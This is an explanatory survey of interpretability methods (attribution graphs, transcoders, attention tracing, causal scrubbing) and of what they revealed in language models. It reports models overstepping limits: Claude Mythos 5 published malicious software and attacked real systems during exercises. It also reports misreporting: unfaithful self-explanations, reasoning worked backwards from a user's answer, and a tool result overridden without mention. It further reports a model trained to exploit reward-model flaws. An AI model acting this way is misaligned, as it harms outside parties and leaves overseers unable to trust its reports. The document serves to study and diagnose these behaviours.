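In the replacement model, the transcoder's reconstructions replace every MLP output, while the attention layers run as usual. Each reconstruction adds a small error to the residual stream, which the next layer's features read, so the errors build up. The best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

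A replacement model that often gives a different answer from the original is a poor guide to why the original gave its answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain. They run the original on the prompt, measure the error $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from that run. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it.

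The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. Adding $y - \hat{y}$ to $\hat{y}$ gives $y$ whatever $\hat{y}$ is, so an untrained transcoder would match just as well, with the error terms supplying most of the computation. The quality of an explanation depends on how much of the computation goes through the features. (It also depends on mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the replacement responds to internal changes as the original does.)

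### Nodes, edges and why the effects add up

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors, and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input. The weight covers every route that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. For two features it is

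$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $J_{\ell \to t}$ is a matrix that accounts for the frozen attention heads and rescaling between them. If there are no heads or rescaling between them, each term is the dot product of $d_s^{\,\ell}$ and $e_t$.

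The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 2.0 from a Texas feature (activation 5, weight 0.4), 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature (activation 3, weight 0.5) and −0.5 from an error node. Its input is 3.0. If its threshold is 1.0, the input exceeds it, so the feature's activation is also 3.0.

The effects add up only because the researchers froze the attention patterns. Suppose a "city" feature makes an attention head attend to the word "Dallas", where a Texas feature supplies one unit of information for the head to copy. The head gives "Dallas" 80% of its attention when the city feature is active and 20% when it isn't. With both features active, the head delivers 0.8 units. With only the Texas feature it delivers 0.2, and with only the city feature it delivers nothing, so the separate effects don't add up to 0.8. If the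 attention is frozen at 80%, the head multiplies the information by 0.8, and the method attributes the whole effect to the Texas feature and none to the city feature, although the city feature largely determined where the head attended.

Rescaling causes a similar problem, because the scale depends on everything in the residual stream. Freezing the scale turns this step into multiplication by a constant. The only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds.

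### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each target's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

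$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The graph completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or token embeddings rather than errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to error nodes.

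Suppose the prompt activates one feature, which activates another, which raises a logit, and an error supplies 20% of the input at each step. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, because a path from the prompt to the logit must avoid the error at all three steps. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph made with ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, had a completeness score of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37.

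Cross-layer features help by shortening the paths from the prompt to the output. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information it will need later. The per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

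Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. The table gives the results for a prompt in which the model had to complete an acronym. The scores count everything removed as error.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Grouping features into supernodes

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, "D", mattered. The researchers group such features into a supernode and treat it as a single step.

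Grouping also compensates for feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say 'during'" feature in Haiku, using twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", but each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts.

The researchers choose the groups by hand, according to what they want to show about a prompt, and their simplified diagrams leave out features they consider necessary but uninteresting. The completeness score describes the graph before this step, so it doesn't measure how much the simplified diagram explains.

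### From Dallas to Austin

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues grouped the main features into six supernodes: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas features, with some help from the state features, activate the Texas features. Separately, the capital features activate the "say a capital" features, which raise the logits of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate the "say Austin" features and also raise the logit of "Austin" directly. The shortcut is an edge that runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin" without involving Texas.

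The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself by inhibiting one group of features at a time. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features, left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the capital features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital" directly, the model no longer completed the prompt with a capital.

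Some of these results are less informative than they look. To inhibit a feature, the researchers calculate how the change would alter the MLP outputs, fix the outputs at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers run. Up to that layer, the direct effects on other features must agree with the graph. If the Texas features are in this range, the fact that they weaken when the Dallas features are inhibited does not confirm the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which depend on steps after that layer and could have contradicted the graph.

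The researchers also made large changes to the features. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that zeroing is too weak because the features capture only part of each mechanism. But a negative value does more than remove a signal, as Ahmad and colleagues showed for single neurons. The experiments are therefore good evidence that these features can push the answer in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence of how much the original answer depended on them.

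For the swap that produced "Sacramento", the researchers made a second graph from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same structure, with California where Texas had been. They returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited its Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland graph. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the changed answer shows that the step from state to capital can use whatever state the features represent. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger interventions.

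In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) looked for this structure on more prompts in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. They wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. Grouping one graph's features by hand can take one to two hours, so they had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into supernodes, for about five cents a graph.

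This produced a supernode for the middle step on 97 of the 100 prompts. A person who checked the other three found suitable features in two. Setting the middle-step features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. The automatic groups also scored at least as well as human-made ones on tests of how well a description matches its group. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture known structure, probably because the language model was given only the features' descriptions, not their locations or connections.

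### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention removes the most important step from some explanations. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Earlier work on induction heads had already explained this in much smaller models.

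The same problem arises when Haiku has to choose which of three years World War II ended in. The correct answer is option B, and the graph traces Haiku's answer back to the letter "B" in the question. The graph doesn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was correct, because that information affected the answer by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to.

A graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about a person may require knowing what kept the "can't answer" features off, but they don't appear in the graph. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about a known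 person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and concentrating on features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

Error nodes have effects but no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. They are most common on unusual text, because the transcoder had few similar examples to learn from. When someone used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku for malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see which features led to the refusal but not what in the request had activated them.

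### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain where heads attend. A head gives each earlier position a score that depends on the residual stream at the current position, $x_q$ (the query side), and at the earlier one, $x_k$ (the key side). If SAEs rewrite both as sums of features, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

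$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

$W_{QK}$ is a matrix made from the head's weights. Each term is the amount by which one query-side feature and one key-side feature together raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by the size of their terms.

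For the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found that some heads at the word "Sally" match features for a first name with features for a title that comes before a name. These heads therefore attend to "Aunt" and add the information that the name belongs to an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts instead. They had to alter about 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

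In the multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature on the key side made the attention heads attend to option B. Suppressing the feature there and adding it to option A or C changed the model's answer to that option. Kamath and colleagues traced the feature partly to features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes kept them from tracing the rest.

Tracing which heads carry an edge is impractical when features are many layers apart, because the number of possible paths through the heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by putting an SAE at every layer, but this makes the effects that pass through the MLPs nonlinear. The feature pairs also explain a head's score for one position, while its attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*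 (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the scores into a few interpretable dimensions instead of pairs of learned features.

Another remedy is to replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced a sparse imitation of attention called Lorsa. The researchers combined it with transcoders to replace every layer of a two-layer transformer, and traced how the model repeats a sequence from earlier in the text. The research group OpenMOSS has since built complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows one of the group's graphs for the Dallas prompt. Users can look up which pairs of features determined where each attention unit in the graph attended. But replacing more of the model can add more error.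 Kamath and colleagues had tried to replace attention too, but errors built up across the layers and dominated the graphs.

Researchers can also change the model so that it uses less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. The further-trained model's graphs needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original model's graphs to account for 90% of the attribution. However, the simpler graphs explain the altered model rather than the original GPT-2.

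### Open tools and replications

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote an open-source library, circuit-tracer, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It makes attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the website Neuronpedia lets people make them without writing code. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to a model that processes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to image generators.

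Several groups wrote their own versions of the method and compared results in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. On small models, they reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs generally made sense, though some parts were unreadable. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference wasn't dramatic.

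They also found that a replacement model that imitates the original more closely doesn't always give a better graph. Fine-tuning a set of transcoders to match GPT-2's predictions brought the replacement model's predictions much closer to GPT-2's, but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The joint report also identifies some failures. In many graphs, error nodes blocked the important paths. Transcoders can also break a smooth structure into pieces. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, somewhat like the modular addition network. The attribution graphs instead contained "lookup table" features for particular combinations of numbers. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly give a rule for adding any two numbers.

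Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had partly explained how the model does this task, finding neurons that raise the logits of years after the one in the prompt and lower those of earlier years. The top prediction of Goodfire's replacement model matched GPT-2's on 59% of tokens, and its most influential features were clearly related to the task.

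But the comparison of years was harder to see in the features than in the neurons. One of the most influential features favoured years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 90. Another was active only when the starting year was 11. A feature that favoured small numbers, which are often wrong here, ranked fourteenth of 137. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

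### Transcoder features that are really neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons, although Ameisen and colleagues found neurons worse than transcoder features on all their measures. The paper examined 13 open per-layer transcoders and called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the features but 58% to 83% of feature activations, with the highest shares in the largest model. They also made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder.

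Most of the other features depended on the random numbers that training started from. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in these starting numbers, and just 22,000 features appeared in both. The layer the transcoders imitated has 20,480 neuron directions, counting positive and negative activations separately. A replacement model built from the strongest neurons and a small trained correction matched the original model's predictions more closely than a transcoder-based one did, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

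These results weaken the case for training transcoders, at least for late layers, but transcoders still have some advantages. At practical levels of sparsity, one widely used set of transcoders gave higher replacement scores than neurons. Transcoders also had features for about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, while almost no single neuron picked out any of them. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features that responded only to "red".

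## What tracing has shown about particular outputs

Lindsey and colleagues traced several kinds of output from Claude 3.5 Haiku besides the Dallas completion. Their method worked on about a quarter of prompts. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them "undoubtedly a biased sample".

### Adding 36 and 59

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The attribution graph for this answer contains two routes that run side by side, rather than a memorised sum or the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

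One route estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit exactly. A "lookup table" feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two routes favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for the "95" in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate. Nothing in this process forces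 the explanation to match the computation. (Because the graph has error nodes, it can't rule out that some carrying happens too.)

The best test of the lookup feature used text with no plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in some lists of academic references, including one that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku correctly predicts 1995 as the year of that volume, which equals 1959 (the year before the journal began) + 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit of the sum, since 9 + 9 = 18.

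### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began. This suggests that candidate rhymes were available before Haiku wrote the line, rather than being found only at the end.

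Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku write a line that ended naturally in "habit". The researchers also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at different positions, and it changed the last word only at the line break. The planned word affected the middle of the line too, because the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like".

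When researchers injected the word "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time. This shows that the model can usually follow an injected plan, but it doesn't show how often the model makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

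*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two networks that start as copies of the model. One describes an activation in a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both networks for rebuilding the activation accurately.

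The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". This kind of planning is therefore not limited to one model or tool, although both studies used the same couplet.

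### Answering when a name seems familiar

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The graphs suggest that Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate the "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name activates them further through "unknown name" features. Jordan's name activates "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.

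Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it respond with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make it decline. Most of the experiments also required changes much larger than the features' natural activations. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

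This partial mechanism still helps explain an error. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write, but it declined when they asked for one by Josh Batson, a member of their team. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Haiku seems to have responded to a familiar name as if it had the answer. This explains why it gave a title instead of declining, but not why it gave that particular title.

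### Written reasoning that works backwards

Haiku has no direct way to calculate cos(23423). In one conversation it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. In another, the problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8. (The true value is about 0.755.)

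In the second graph, features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a value that would lead to it. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. For comparison, they made the same change in a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate. Haiku always found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever the user suggested. This second test needs no access to the network's activations, so it supports the graph independently. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion at all, probably because the method freezes attention.

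### What an existence proof can support

One well-tested case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The couplet shows that a model trained to predict the next word can select a later one in advance, and the addition case shows that a model's description of its own method can be wrong.

Such cases don't show how common a mechanism is. The figure of a quarter measures how often the method worked. The method may work best on simple mechanisms, so the prompts it failed on may involve different ones. The researchers also knew roughly what to look for in the cosine problem, and misleading reasoning would be harder to find if they didn't already suspect it.

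A graph that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues think that their method has a very significant chance of missing a computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problems should only slightly reduce concern about a dangerous model.

### Causes in the network and causes in training

The question "Why did the model do that?" can be about the features that produced the output or about whatever in training gave the model those features. Activity in the "known answer" features caused the false Karpathy citation. The training cause would be whatever linked those features to familiar names rather than to known facts. Lindsey and colleagues propose in general terms that early training rewards plausible guesses and later training teaches the model to decline, but they did not trace the error to particular training data.

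A developer who knows the internal cause of a behaviour may be able to detect or suppress it in an existing model, but usually needs to know the training cause to prevent it in the next one.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model knowing in advance what its training had taught it. Another team had trained it to exploit known flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of them when the conversation format was removed. Inhibiting this feature and related ones reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The training had tied the hidden goal of exploiting these flaws to the assistant role, so the features were active even when the goal was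 irrelevant.

### OpenAI's search for the features behind bad answers

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI used an SAE to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations by comparing the model before and after the harmful training, then testing the features that had changed most. But the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and the method requires a well-behaved model for comparison.

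Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore compared good and bad answers from the same model to the same prompts. For each feature they calculated

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. A positive score means that the feature made the answer more likely. This is attribution patching with an average in place of a contrasting prompt. They averaged the scores over the prompt and subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one. A feature that helps both answers equally, such as one for medical vocabulary, then cancels out.

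They applied this to a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information and to another that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they selected the 100 highest-scoring features, then added or subtracted each feature's direction while the model wrote new answers. GPT-5 graded the answers. More of these features changed the model's behaviour than of those chosen by the older method.

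The same feature scored highest in both cases. Adding it to well-behaved models increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature because, on ordinary text, it was most active in heated political commentary.

Adding a direction shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, while the attribution score estimates whether it did so in the original answers. That estimate has the usual inaccuracies of attribution patching. It's also unclear why one feature should drive two very different behaviours. The researchers already knew the training cause in the health case, because they had chosen the training data, but in the other case they found only an internal cause.

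The harmful training also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that several of the features whose activity fell most were related to helpful assistant personas and contributed to good behaviour. An explanation that lists only the features behind the bad answers would leave these out.

### A fault traced back to the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language the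 model would switch to well before it switched, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

The model had so little reason to infer these languages that the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The investigation identified an internal cause and a likely training cause. Finding the predicted examples supports the training cause, but retraining the model without them would be a stronger test.

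In another case the researchers found only an internal cause. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had calculated the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. An "ends in 91" feature was active on the original problem, and the model attended to that earlier answer more strongly than to the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

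NLA descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text the model had read, because there is no similar way to check a claim about what the model "suspects".

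### The 2026 security incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside systems installed.

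Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that the models believed the targets were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning, but it later withdrew this explanation. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in its reasoning in only about 1% of its actions.

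The researchers then edited the record of the incident and reran the model from chosen points. In one edit, just before the model committed to its plan, they strengthened the evidence that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. It abandoned the original plan in every rerun only when they added an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the same attack. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model immediately in 90% of reruns, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

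Anthropic named two causes, biased reasoning and recklessness, which describe a pattern in the model's behaviour rather than a mechanism in the network. To study the network itself, the researchers used NLAs and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Representations of words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, NLA descriptions suggested that it was real.

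Anthropic considers these results only weakly suggestive that the model had doubts it didn't express. Some NLA descriptions also mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so they may just describe the text. Like probes, both tools only read activations, so they can't show that a hidden doubt or a rationalisation affected what the model did. The experiments that did change the model's behaviour edited the text it read. Anthropic was more confident in its earlier summary of tests on Mythos 5, where it reported that the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive.

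The researchers also looked for a root cause in training, but found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in records of reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it, but that doesn't explain where it came from.

Similar incidents can have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The same clues might not have helped with Mythos 5, which mostly set aside the evidence that it was outside the exercise.

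Mythos 5 also acted against real people during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) separates the security weaknesses that made this possible from the question of why the model acted as it did. To study why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies gave similar results. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation is therefore not enough to explain the attacks. Because this evidence covers only behaviour and stated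 reasoning, it doesn't identify a cause inside the model or in its training.

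## Faithfulness: whether the reconstruction works as the original does

Researchers call a reconstruction faithful in at least three senses. It may match the original's outputs on the prompts they tested, or on new prompts as well. It may also respond as the original does when someone changes a value inside both, which is called mechanistic faithfulness.

A hypothetical machine adds two numbers, each from 0 to 99. It adds the last digits, turns a carry wheel from 0 to 1 if they come to 10 or more, and then adds the tens and the carry. Someone tries 500 sums, writes the answers in a table, and offers the table as a reconstruction. The table matches the machine on those sums but has no entries for the others. Once extended to all 10,000 possible sums, it gives the right output for anything the machine can add.

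If someone jams the carry wheel at 0, the machine gives 85 for 36 + 59 instead of 95, but still gets 36 + 52 right. Nobody could have predicted this from the table, which has no carry wheel. Printing the carry beside each answer wouldn't help. The entry for 36 + 59 would read "carry 1, answer 95", and the printed carries would match the machine's on every sum, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness requires. But changing that 1 to a 0 would leave the printed answer at 95.

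Nobody can write a complete table for a language model, because there are far too many possible prompts. Tests can only sample them, and a reconstruction that does well on the sample may still differ from the model on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function and fail on unfamiliar text. They hope to make this less likely by training on varied text and by requiring the transcoder to match every layer rather than just the final output.

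Matching activations more closely doesn't always make the outputs match more closely. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added terms to their neuron-based replacement model, its activations moved closer to the original's but its predictions did not. They concluded that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test a fully stated hypothesis about a network's steps. Any such hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a part represents only whether a number is greater than 3, swapping its activation for 8 with its activation for 5 should not change the network's output.

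Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the right answer is "yes". The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. D's activation should stand for "yes", so the algorithm draws another input with the same answer, such as (1, 9, 2).
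2. For that input, A should stand for "no" and B for "yes". The algorithm draws a new input for each, such as (2, 8, 8) for A and (7, 4, 0) for B.
3. It computes A from the first number, 2, and B from the second number, 4, filling in the numbers that shouldn't matter at random.
4. It takes C's activation from a random input.
5. It runs D on these activations and reads the network's answer.

All that remains of (5, 6, 7) is the fact that the answer is "yes". If the hypothesis is right, the network should still give that answer. If C had instead been checking the second number and B did nothing, these swaps would often make a right answer wrong.

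The algorithm does this for many inputs and compares the average loss with the network's normal loss. Redwood Research reported results on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled.

One test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the researchers also specified how the pair of heads does its check, the network kept 88% of its performance. Specifying how the other head works instead gave 84%, and specifying both gave 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more ways to fail. (The most detailed one combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.)

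The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the hypothesis specifies. A hypothesis with only one step, from the whole input to the output, permits no swaps and always scores 100%.

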